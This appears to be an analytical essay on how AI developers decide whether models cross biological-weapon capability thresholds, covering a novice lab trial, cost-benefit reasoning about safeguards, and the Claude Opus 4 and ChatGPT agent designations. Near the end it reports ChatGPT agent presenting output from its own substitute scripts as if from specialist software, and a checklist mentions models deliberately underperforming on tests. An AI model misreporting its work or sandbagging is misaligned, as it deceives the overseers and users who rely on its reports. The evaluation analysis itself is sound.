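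A test result that soundly excludes a threshold can become outdated. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it is difficult to rule out that better supporting software will one day make a released system dangerous, so a developer needs a large margin between the test result and the threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how companies set this margin, either in months or in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better methods. UK AISI says that confidence in an argument from inability should fall as results approach the threshold.

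Written tests do not cover some steps, chiefly those that need hands-on laboratory skill. If lacking that skill stops novices, and a model cannot supply it, a developer can still exclude a biological threshold even when the model beats experts on every written test. The evidence on whether it stops them is mixed. In a pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, people with Claude did no better at basic laboratory work than people with only the internet. But both groups did surprisingly well, which suggests that the barrier may be lower than many experts had thought. The pilot had only eight participants, and the tasks were simple. A reader who had learned pipetting as a high-school intern, replying to the online essay *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, called the need to learn it "a very thin line of defense".

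Computer-based studies cannot resolve this question. Scale Labs, the research group of a data company, reports that novices with AI help outscored trained experts on several biosecurity benchmarks, but the novices did not have to do lab work such as keeping cells alive.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, and gave each of them four hours of training in using AI models. They then randomly assigned 77 to a group with AI models and 76 to a group with only the internet.

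Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks from late June 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Both groups could use search engines and YouTube. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without active safety classifiers. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start, GPT-5 from day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 from day 35.

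Three of the five tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) modelled the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of all three tasks as the main endpoint. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

| Task | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Precise pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
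| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI help could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

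The interval is wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.2.

Because the main endpoint gave so little information, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplied success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that it increased success. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). These estimates use more of the data, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so the estimates deserve less weight than a result planned in advance.

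A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the group finished the cell culture task about six days earlier. This is consistent with AI helping novices get started more than it helped them finish.

#### Does the trial exclude a doubling?

Thresholds use words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", not multiples, so a doubling is only a convenient benchmark. All three intervals include ratios of both 1 and 2, so the trial does not exclude a doubling or establish that AI helped.

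The lack of a significant difference does not prove safety, nor does the factor of 1.4 prove danger. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if AI had no effect. Excluding a dangerously large effect requires showing that the data would be surprising if the effect were that large, so the relevant number is the upper end of the interval.

The 95% credible interval for the pooled estimate excludes effects larger than about 2.6-fold on a typical task. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters linked a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future trial to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 models fell well short of that level in this trial, which is somewhat reassuring. The trial's result surprised most experts, and several lowered their risk estimates, according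 to METR.

It is less clear whether the trial understates what the models could do. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although models can help diagnose a problem from a photograph. Hong and colleagues accept that more skilled users might have benefited more. But people who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed much. The models also gave wrong DNA sequences and materials in the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

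The laboratory setting could bias the result in either direction. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or link the steps into one project, which made their work easier than an attacker's. But they had only 156 hours, and a determined attacker could take much longer.

#### What the trial can tell us about newer models

The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants had only for the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case at the frontier. They mention that specialised biology models released since make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, the task that gave participants the most trouble. A developer therefore cannot treat 2.6 as an upper limit for a model released in late 2026, though the trial's age is not evidence that newer models give a large uplift.

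The internet group's results should stay useful longer. Experts had disagreed about how much novices could do without AI, and the trial provides a baseline. METR expects this to help researchers interpret a later finding that, for example, AI raised success by 15 percentage points. But the trial cost $1.9 million, and a team of four spent more than a year on it. Four frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory.

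### Checking a claim of exclusion

A system card that claims to exclude a threshold should let a reader answer the questions below. If it does not, the model may still be below the threshold, but the reader has to take the developer's word for it.

1. Which skill does the model lack, and why could nobody cause the harm without it? A general statement that the model "performed poorly" does not answer this.
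2. Did the model actually do badly? If it matched or beat the experts, the test cannot support exclusion, and the claim needs other evidence, such as a laboratory study.
3. How many attempts did the testers make, and how different were they? Three divided by the number of independent attempts gives a rough upper bound when there were no successes. The developer should have said beforehand what rate would be too high.
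4. Which version did they test? It should be one that hardly ever refuses, with good tools and with fine-tuning if attackers could do that themselves. The effort should match what a plausible attacker could spend.
5. Did anyone read the failed attempts? Broken software, a refusal or a deliberate poor performance can all look like a lack of ability.
6. If the evidence is a trial with people, what is the upper end of the interval, and how large an uplift could the trial have detected? "Not statistically significant" is not an answer.
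7. Which models produced the evidence, and when? An exclusion based on an older model needs a reason to think that the new one is no more helpful, and one close to the threshold needs an allowance for improvement before the next round of tests.
8. If the developer argues that the model is weaker than an earlier one, how did it clear the earlier one? The Frontier Model Forum accepts such comparisons in two cases. The earlier model may have been safe without special safeguards, or it may have been safe because of particular safeguards, in which case the new model needs similar ones. Only a comparison with a model that was safe without them can exclude a threshold.

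## Choosing safeguards when the tests settle nothing

When a claim of exclusion fails those checks, the developer still has to release the model under some set of safeguards or hold it back. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient may have a serious disease and no available test can settle it. In Pauker and Kassirer's method, which de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) review in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, the doctor works out how probable the disease must be before treating is better than not treating, then compares that threshold with the estimated probability that the patient has the disease. The threshold varies widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before they start chemotherapy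 for a suspicious lung lesion.

### When safeguards are worth their cost

A developer can do the same calculation. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, H the expected harm that the stricter safeguards avert if it is, and C the cost of those safeguards. C covers computing power, staff time, lost customers and the legitimate work that the safeguards block. Assume the developer incurs C whether or not the model is above the threshold.

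If the developer applies the safeguards, it loses C. If it does not, it can expect to lose p × H. The safeguards are therefore worth applying when

p > C/H.

The doctors' formula gives the same answer. It divides the harm of treating a healthy patient by the sum of that harm and the net benefit of treating a sick one. Here the formula is C / (C + (H − C)), which simplifies to C/H.

If C is 1 and H is 50, in any common unit, the cut-off is 2%. A developer that is 95% sure its model is below the threshold has p = 5%, so its expected loss is 2.5 without the safeguards and 1 with them. It should apply them unless it becomes more than 98% sure that the model is below the threshold.

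If C is instead 25, the cut-off rises to 50%. On the same evidence, the developer still expects to lose 2.5 without the safeguards, but they would cost 25, so it should not apply them.

How sure a developer must be to "rule out" a threshold therefore depends on what the safeguards cost. Anthropic's 2025 policy instead set the same four-part requirement at every threshold, which is sensible where C/H is small but much harder to defend where it is large.

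H is the hardest number to estimate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests a method. The developer first estimates the risk without its AI assistant, and then the risk if it released the assistant with no safeguards. Next it measures how much time people need to get around the safeguards and combines this with an estimate of how much effort attackers are willing to put in, which gives the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. For a model above the threshold, H is the risk of releasing the assistant without safeguards minus the risk of releasing it with them.

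Each step involves guesswork, so it helps to see how the cut-off changes if H is wrong by a factor of ten.

| | H = 5 | H = 50 | H = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| C = 25 | never | 50% | 5% |

"Never" means the safeguards cost more than the harm they prevent, so they are not worth applying even to a model that is certainly above the threshold. A developer with serious doubts about its model would apply the cheap safeguards in all three columns. For the expensive safeguards, the tenfold errors change the answer completely.

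*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) considers cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it struggles with harms that nobody can quantify. It describes an alternative from climate and disaster planning called robust decision making, in which planners test each option against many plausible futures, but says such techniques are largely untested for frontier AI. The table is a crude version of that method, and it supports the "cannot rule out" rule much more firmly for cheap safeguards than for expensive ones.

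### Why filters are easy and pauses are hard

Anthropic's classifiers are close to the first case. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic expected them to add only a moderate amount of computation and to block legitimate requests in only a narrow range of traffic. Nine months later, it judged that it had implemented the whole ASL-3 Standard at "reasonable costs".

Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which gives his own views, lists other ongoing work for staff. They have to build the classifiers into live products, deal with customers whose work is wrongly blocked, rule on exemption requests, and make sure that partner companies selling access to the models run the same classifiers. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, though nobody at Anthropic had to stop building models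 to achieve it.

Halting a training run, which OpenAI's 2025 framework requires at Critical, is closer to the second case, or beyond it, because it also delays every later model that builds on the work. Security against states may be even more burdensome. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to achieve it within about two years except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting its models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

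A pause may also avert less harm than it seems, because attackers can use a competitor's model. Karnofsky argues against one company slowing down alone partly for this kind of reason. A filter on one company's model also achieves little if an equally able model has none. But filters have small enough downsides that they could still be worthwhile even if H were much smaller than the company thought.

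People also disagree about what to count in C. Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", which is roughly H divided by C. He contrasts this with the view that companies should make the strictest possible commitments because their business goals have no value worth balancing against risk. Someone who holds that view would count the delay to useful medicines in C but not the company's lost revenue, and so would get a lower cut-off.

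Companies are biased in the other direction because they bear nearly all of C, while most of H would fall on other people. If a company counted only a tenth of the harm in the first example, its cut-off would rise from 2% to 20%.

Even people without a commercial interest may set the figure too high. de Rooij and colleagues found that the calculated cut-off for treating tuberculosis of the lung was a probability of around 2% to 3%, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors find it worse to cause a death by unnecessary treatment than to let one happen by withholding treatment. Developers may feel similarly about safeguards, since they hear from the customers they block but would rarely learn of an attack they had prevented.

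### The case for the rule

The main argument for the rule is that one of the two possible errors is much worse than the other. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo that the company wanted to "bias towards caution" if it could not rule out that a model would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon. He compared the 10 or 100 people most terrorists might kill with the millions who died of COVID.

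Boaz Barak of OpenAI took the same position on ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. He could not say for sure that it would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*). In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised OpenAI for adopting the safeguards without definitive evidence.

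This argument concerns H and does not settle the value of p. If H is large enough, even a tiny p would justify the safeguards, and a company could end up applying them to models that no expert worries about. The rule avoids this only if the company can still show that weak models fall below the threshold.

Companies can also learn from running safeguards before they need them. Anthropic said it decided on stricter protections before it knew whether its next model required them because it wanted to be ready and expected the protections to need several rounds of improvement. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had already tried early versions of its safeguards on models such as o3, which were still below High, and had used the experience to improve its filters and human review. In the calculation, practice adds a benefit that does not depend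 on p, so it can justify safeguards on a model that is probably harmless. That benefit should shrink with each release, so it justifies a tenth precautionary designation less well than the first.

Gathering good evidence also takes too long. Anthropic noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. OpenAI added safeguards while it invested in laboratory studies of how much its models help novices, and said it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happened before settling on safeguards. Under the rule, a company can release a model with safeguards while it gathers the evidence.

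### Four objections

Filters block some legitimate research. Nolan points out that the abilities that worry OpenAI could also lead to life-saving medicines, and Teran asked how the company would balance researchers' needs against security. OpenAI accepted this tradeoff deliberately. It trains the versions available to the general public to explain subjects such as virology at a high level but withhold step-by-step laboratory help, which honest biologists also want.

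Both companies reply that they can make exceptions. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from certain filters but still monitors them. OpenAI pays for trusted developers of biosecurity tools to use its biology model, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. This is a good answer for established institutions but a weaker one for a new laboratory or an independent scientist, because Anthropic's conditions include an existing relationship with the company and a record of complying with its usage policy.

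The rule also makes warnings less informative. If a company applies stricter safeguards to twenty models, each with a 5% chance of being above the threshold, on average only one of them will be above it. Outsiders who read "cannot rule out" twenty times may reasonably stop paying attention, and they have no way to pick out a model whose chance is 90%.

Anthropic acknowledged that its own uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time, and thinks a company that slowed down alone during that period would mostly seem to be "crying wolf".

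Developers could largely meet this objection by publishing a rough estimate of p with each designation. Karnofsky favours a similar approach, in which companies regularly report the level of risk, whatever it is, without having to argue that they have met a standard. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, think such reports make companies more transparent, but point out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

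When safeguards are burdensome, the company has a reason to declare the threshold excluded. In the earlier examples, writing "excluded" spares it a loss of 1 for a filter and 25 for a pause. Karnofsky describes an "enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the abilities that would have required a pause, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. Perrigo notes that the company would face no outside penalty for an unreasonable call beyond possible damage to its reputation.

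Anthropic dealt with this in 2026 by dropping its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but on balance they preferred that it be honest about its limits rather than make a promise it would not keep. Another remedy is to keep the commitment and let outsiders judge whether the company has shown that a model is below the threshold. Karnofsky supports outside review but calls it experimental. The company would find it hard to answer an unreasonable reviewer in public, because the evidence is secret, and few organisations are both qualified and independent enough to review. Neither remedy is a reason to give up the rule for filters, where the temptation is small.

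Finally, the rule lets a company release a model without knowing what it can do. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticises Anthropic for treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4, although its 2023 policy had promised a definition by then. A spokesperson called that policy outdated. Defenders can reply that Anthropic also had to rule out the next threshold up before release. Ruling it out limits how dangerous the model can be, but does not show how likely the model is to be above the lower threshold, which matters if not releasing it is also an option.

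Suppose that a model above the threshold would cause an expected harm of 55 under ordinary safeguards. Stricter safeguards cost 1 and avert 50 of this, which leaves 5. Withholding the model averts all of it but costs 3 in lost benefits. The expected losses are:

| Probability of being above the threshold | Ordinary safeguards | Stricter safeguards | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.55 | 1.05 | 3 |
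| 5% | 2.75 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 90% | 49.5 | 5.5 | 3 |

Stricter safeguards are the best choice when the probability is between 2% and 40%, and above 40% the company should withhold the model. A company that writes only "cannot rule out" does not tell readers whether the probability is above or below 40%. A reader should therefore ask for a rough upper limit on the probability and an estimate of the harm that the stricter safeguards would fail to prevent.

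Companies can also choose an option between general release and no release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares several kinds of access to the most advanced models by the cyber harm each would allow. Using estimates for June 2026, it finds that only internal use falls clearly within its acceptable range. Access for trusted customers might too, but only if independent audits confirmed that the controls worked. These estimates rest on assumed scenarios, and the paper does not claim they are precise. OpenAI's framework, in a passage quoted by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows for such choices by letting the Safety Advisory Group recommend different deployment conditions if safeguards are insufficient.

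### Acting only on positive evidence

If developers instead waited for confirmation that a model was above the threshold, their warnings would mean more, and researchers would keep their access for longer. But if confirmation means being about 95% sure, waiting for it makes sense only if the loss from applying safeguards (C) is nearly as large as the harm they avert (H). With C = 1 and H = 50, a developer whose model had a 50% chance of being above the threshold would accept an expected loss of 25 to avoid a loss of 1.

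The wait could also be very long. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after it activated ASL-3 protections. If it had required such evidence, Claude Opus 4 would have spent all that time under ordinary safeguards. That might have done no harm, but nobody could have known that in advance.

The two rules also give developers different incentives to improve their tests. A developer that waits for positive evidence can keep its ordinary safeguards by testing badly. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, poor tests leave it with the stricter safeguards, and only better tests could justify relaxing them.

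Early-warning alerts are a compromise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers applied stricter safeguards in 2025, either because a model had triggered an alert or because they could not rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a threshold. A company that relies on alerts acts on a high test score without waiting for confirmation, but weak elicitation can still produce a score too low to trigger the alert.

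### Testing further before release

A developer could instead delay the release and run more tests, but this helps only if the results could change its decision. Pauker and Kassirer worked out when a test can do that, and de Rooij and colleagues give the formulas. The formulas depend on C, H, how often the test flags a model that is above the threshold, and how often it clears one that is below.

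If a study gets the answer right 80% of the time in both cases, and the safeguards cost 1 and avert a loss of 50, the study can change the developer's decision only if p is between about 0.5% and 7.5%. Above 7.5%, p would still exceed the 2% cut-off after a clear result, so the developer would apply the safeguards anyway. If the safeguards cost 25 instead, the study can change the decision for any p between 20% and 80%. Delaying a release for more tests therefore makes most sense when the safeguards are expensive.

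Real studies can be much less reliable than this. The laboratory trial with 153 novices had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If we treat a doubling as the threshold and assume a 5% false-positive rate, a negative result would justify leaving out the cheap safeguards only if p was already below about 3%.

A company usually does better to apply filters first and continue testing after release. It can turn a filter off if later tests show that the model is harmless, but it cannot take back harmful instructions that the model has already given a user. Halting a training run is harder to reverse, because the company cannot recover the lost months if the model turns out to be harmless.

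## Tracing two provisional designations back to their test results: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

A developer may apply safeguards whatever the next test shows if they are easy to apply and the doubts about the model are serious. Its system card can then report a dozen results that had no effect on the decision. A reader can work through the card in four steps to find out how much a designation depends on evidence.

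1. List the tests the card reports for the capability in question. For each one, note which threshold it addresses, which version of the model the testers used, and whether the safeguards were on.
2. Look for a score that the developer fixed in advance, such as a mark below which it would consider the threshold excluded. Without one, the developer can read the same result either way.
3. Find the sentence that states the decision, and see which results, if any, the developer gives as its reasons.
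4. Ask whether any plausible result would have changed the decision. Imagine much lower scores, then much higher ones, and check whether the developer would have chosen different safeguards. What the company said about its plans before testing is often the best evidence.

A decision is *decoupled* from a test if every plausible result would have led to the same decision. The test may still be worth running, for instance to help the developer choose which protections to build. But its result cannot have been a reason for the decision, even if the card presents it as one.

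### The biology results for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and, on the same day, a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports tests of both, often beside results for their predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, also an ASL-2 model. Readers can therefore compare a model that received the stricter safeguards with two that did not.

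The threshold was CBRN-3, and the published evidence on it concerns only biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own. It left nuclear and radiological testing to a US government agency and does not publish the results.

Anthropic reported seven kinds of biology test for CBRN-3, and had fixed a score in advance for six of them.

| Test | Score fixed in advance | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 |
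|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Uplift up to 2.8× is acceptable; 5× or more adds significant risk | 2.53× | 1.70× | 1.53× |
| Virology task 1, done by the model alone | Under 50% excludes; over 80% confirms | 83% | 55% | Lower than Sonnet 4 |
| Virology task 2, done by the model alone | Same | 72% | 63.5% | Lower than Sonnet 4 |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |
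| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A workable design that also evades several screening methods | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Laboratory research questions | Human level on all four sets | Three of four | Close on three | Lower than Sonnet 4 on three |

The seventh test had no fixed score. Staff of Deloitte, a consultancy, spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the models and then wrote a report. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. Sonnet 4 improved in some parts, but not enough to matter. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

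Four of the tests could not have separated Opus 4 from the ASL-2 models. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the troubleshooting questions, so Anthropic called that test saturated. The new models did slightly worse than the old one on the knowledge questions, and Anthropic thought the human grading was unreliable. No model could produce a DNA design that both worked and evaded screening. Opus 4 reached human level on three of the four sets of laboratory research questions but fell well short on interpreting figures, and meeting the fixed score required human level on all four.

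That leaves the planning trial, the virology tasks and Deloitte's report.

#### The planning trial

Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Uplift is each group's score divided by the internet group's. Every participant made at least one critical failure, although Anthropic reported in a later post that people with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer than the internet group.

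An uplift of 2.53 is on the acceptable side of Anthropic's lower mark of 2.8, but the company judged it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. That was reasonable, because the trial was small and each average has a margin of 11 to 13 points. If we read these margins as 95% confidence intervals, the true uplift for Opus 4 could be between about 1.4 and 4.4.

However, the same calculation gives a range of about 0.95 to 3.0 for Sonnet 4, which also extends past 2.8. Anthropic treated Opus 4's result as too close to the threshold to rule it out, and Sonnet 4's as evidence that the model was below it. On these figures, the trial was stronger evidence that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold than that Opus 4 was, but it did not settle the question for either model.

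The trial may have been unable to confirm that the model had crossed the threshold. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, point out that five times the 25% baseline is 125%. Anthropic's alternative mark was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which would require a score of 105% if it means 80 points on the same scale. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so scores above 100% may have been possible. If they were not, the result would have been unresolved even with a perfect assistant.

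#### The virology tasks and Sonnet 4

In the virology tasks, Opus 4 worked alone with software tools to design sequences and laboratory procedures. It was scored on five attempts at each task. Anthropic had set thresholds at 50% and 80%, and a score between them called for "additional evaluation". Opus 4 scored above 80% on one task and between the thresholds on the other. These results were the strongest evidence in the card that it had reached CBRN-3.

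On both tasks, Sonnet 4 scored between the 50% mark for ruling the capability out and the 80% mark for ruling it in. Anthropic correctly wrote that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold", but its own policy required it to show that the model was below the capability threshold, and a score under 80% does not show that.

So the additional evaluation had to exclude CBRN-3 for Sonnet 4. Apart from the planning trial, it consisted mainly of Deloitte's judgement that Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7 and clearly worse than Opus 4. Participants in the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic described as "likely less capable" than the one it released. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change its decision. The case for excluding CBRN-3 is plausible, since Sonnet 4 was closer to Sonnet 3.7 than to Opus 4 in both the planning trial and Deloitte's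 report, but it is looser than the fixed scores would suggest.

### Anthropic's decision before the tests

In the system card, Anthropic calls ASL-3 for Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional action". Its reasons are the model's stronger results on virus acquisition, the worrying red-teaming sessions and better tool use. Several outside testers had also said that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

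The designation also followed from an earlier decision, which Anthropic describes in a separate report on its ASL-3 safeguards published at the same time. After the launch of Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to apply the stricter protections to its "next, most advanced model", even if it "had not yet determined that they were necessary". Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold not to need them, but it had improved on some biology tests, and Anthropic expected its successors to approach or cross the threshold.

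The tests of Opus 4 could therefore do little to change its safeguards. Under the earlier decision, the model would have been placed under ASL-3 even if it had only matched Sonnet 4 in the planning trial. If it had done far better, Anthropic might have claimed that it had reached CBRN-3, but the safeguards would have been the same. Only a convincing demonstration that the model was below the threshold, a case the earlier decision did not cover, might have led to ASL-2, and that was unlikely for a model more capable than Sonnet 3.7.

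Anthropic also reports that it concentrated its testing on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It does not name ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a focus, which is what one would expect if it had already decided on that model's designation.

The announcement does not make clear whether ASL-3 was required or voluntary. In the background section, Anthropic says that its policy requires the higher standard for any model it has not shown to be far enough below a threshold. It also says that the policy "allows" it to use a higher standard than it is sure it needs, and that it had "proactively" done so. Both statements can be true, since the company could have chosen ASL-3 first and then found that it could not justify a lower standard. The difference matters because Anthropic could drop a voluntary standard at will but would have to keep a required one until it had shown that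 the model was far enough below the threshold.

### Where a test could have stopped the release

The test results for the next threshold, CBRN-4, could have mattered much more, because Anthropic could not release Opus 4 even under ASL-3 unless it could show that the model was far enough below that threshold. No earlier decision had settled whether it was.

Three biology tests addressed this threshold. The first was a set of questions on engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways, written by the biosecurity research group SecureBio. Opus 4 averaged 45%, Sonnet 3.7 41% and Sonnet 4 37%. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10%, so all three models were probably well above expert level. Anthropic set no passing score. It treated a result similar to Sonnet 3.7's as only weak evidence that a model was below the threshold, because comparing each model just with its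 predecessor can hide gradual progress toward the threshold.

The second test was a set of six computational biology tasks, written with the company Faculty, each with a lower and an upper bound. The models scored clearly below the lower bound on four tasks. Half of the new models' outputs exceeded the lower bound on the fifth, as did a substantial number on the sixth. Anthropic found that models could score highly on some tasks by recalling or looking up published work, although the tasks were meant to measure help with new pathogens. This contamination is a fair reason to discount the higher results, but it also means that the test gives little information about the models' actual ability.

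In the third test, one biosecurity expert spent two days discussing weapon design with versions of the models that had no safety training. The expert found that Opus 4 could provide some uplift in at least one place but was about as capable as a similar version of Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was "significantly far away" from CBRN-4.

This exclusion relies heavily on a comparison with Sonnet 3.7. The argument is that Sonnet 3.7 was far below CBRN-4 and Opus 4 is little better at these tasks, so Opus 4 is below it too. The comparison is legitimate because Anthropic had released Sonnet 3.7 without the stricter safeguards. But the same system card reports that Opus 4 was much stronger than Sonnet 3.7 on the virology tasks and that some testers found it qualitatively different. Both conclusions can hold only if the model improved at the kind of help novices need and not at the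 kind experts need. That is possible, and the expert's report supports it, but one person's judgement over two days is weak evidence for the only biological finding that could have blocked the release.

#### Had Anthropic defined ASL-4?

The complaint that Anthropic had not defined ASL-4, as its 2023 policy promised it would, is relevant to this exclusion. The policy said the company would define both the dangerous capabilities and the "warning sign evaluations" for them before it trained an ASL-3 model. By May 2025, Anthropic had released a model under ASL-3 without publishing the ASL-4 safeguards or a full set of warning scores.

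Anthropic replied that its current policy did define the higher thresholds, including CBRN-4, and that it had tested Opus 4 against them before release. It also pointed to its October 2024 revision, which had changed how the ASL standards work.

The two sides were partly talking about different things. Anthropic had defined the capability that would call for ASL-4 protection in biology, so the claim that ASL-4 had no definition was wrong. But it had not described the protections, and it had not kept its promise about tests as first written. A company may revise its policy, and Anthropic published the revision. The objection is that a promise loses most of its value if the company can withdraw it before it has to be kept.

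The missing tests matter more than the missing safeguards for tracing the decision. If Anthropic had fixed the warning scores before training, readers could have compared Opus 4's results with scores that those results had not influenced. But two of the three biology tests had no fixed score, and on the third some results were above the lower bound.

### The biology results for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It combined an existing tool for long online research with a web browser the model can operate and a limited ability to run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes OpenAI's decision to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, though it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI prioritised biological tests and also used them as indicators for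 chemistry.

| Test | Comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on the five stages of making a biological threat | o3 with web access | Both above 20% at every stage |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images | Human average, 40% | Above, but no better than earlier models |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | Best of the models compared, but below both |
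| Questions on hands-on and unwritten knowledge | 80th-percentile PhD expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Between the two |
| Ten hard questions that depend on searching the literature | o3 averaged 1.5 correct | 4 correct |

The card compares the model's results on these tests with those of people or earlier models, but it gives no score at which OpenAI would have placed the model at High. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds for automated tests in advance under its framework, so such scores may exist, but readers cannot check the results against them. The second step of the procedure therefore fails for every test in the table.

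OpenAI's third row also shows that a small change in method can alter how a model compares with experts. When OpenAI released o3, it reported that a version with web access and no refusals scored 43% on the protocol questions, just above the median expert. After removing more contaminated material, it reported a lower score, which put the same model below the median expert.

SecureBio's outside testing was more informative. SecureBio found that the agent performed roughly like o3 on most tasks but better on those that require collecting and combining many sources. The ten hard questions in the table came from this testing. SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong, and the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. If the agent were no better than o3 and had the same chance of success on each question, it would still answer at least four correctly about 5% of the time.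 The improvement is probably real, but ten questions are too few to show its size.

SecureBio's other results were mixed. The agent did almost perfectly on designing DNA fragments for a standard assembly method, and partly succeeded at a task on obtaining a pathogen that would require evading a well-established control. On another task it could not run the specialist software, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as if it had come from the real tool. It scored below o3 on two further question sets, but the product had apparently changed during testing and had begun to answer after a few seconds' thought. Those low scores may reflect the product more than the model, so they could not have ruled out any capability.

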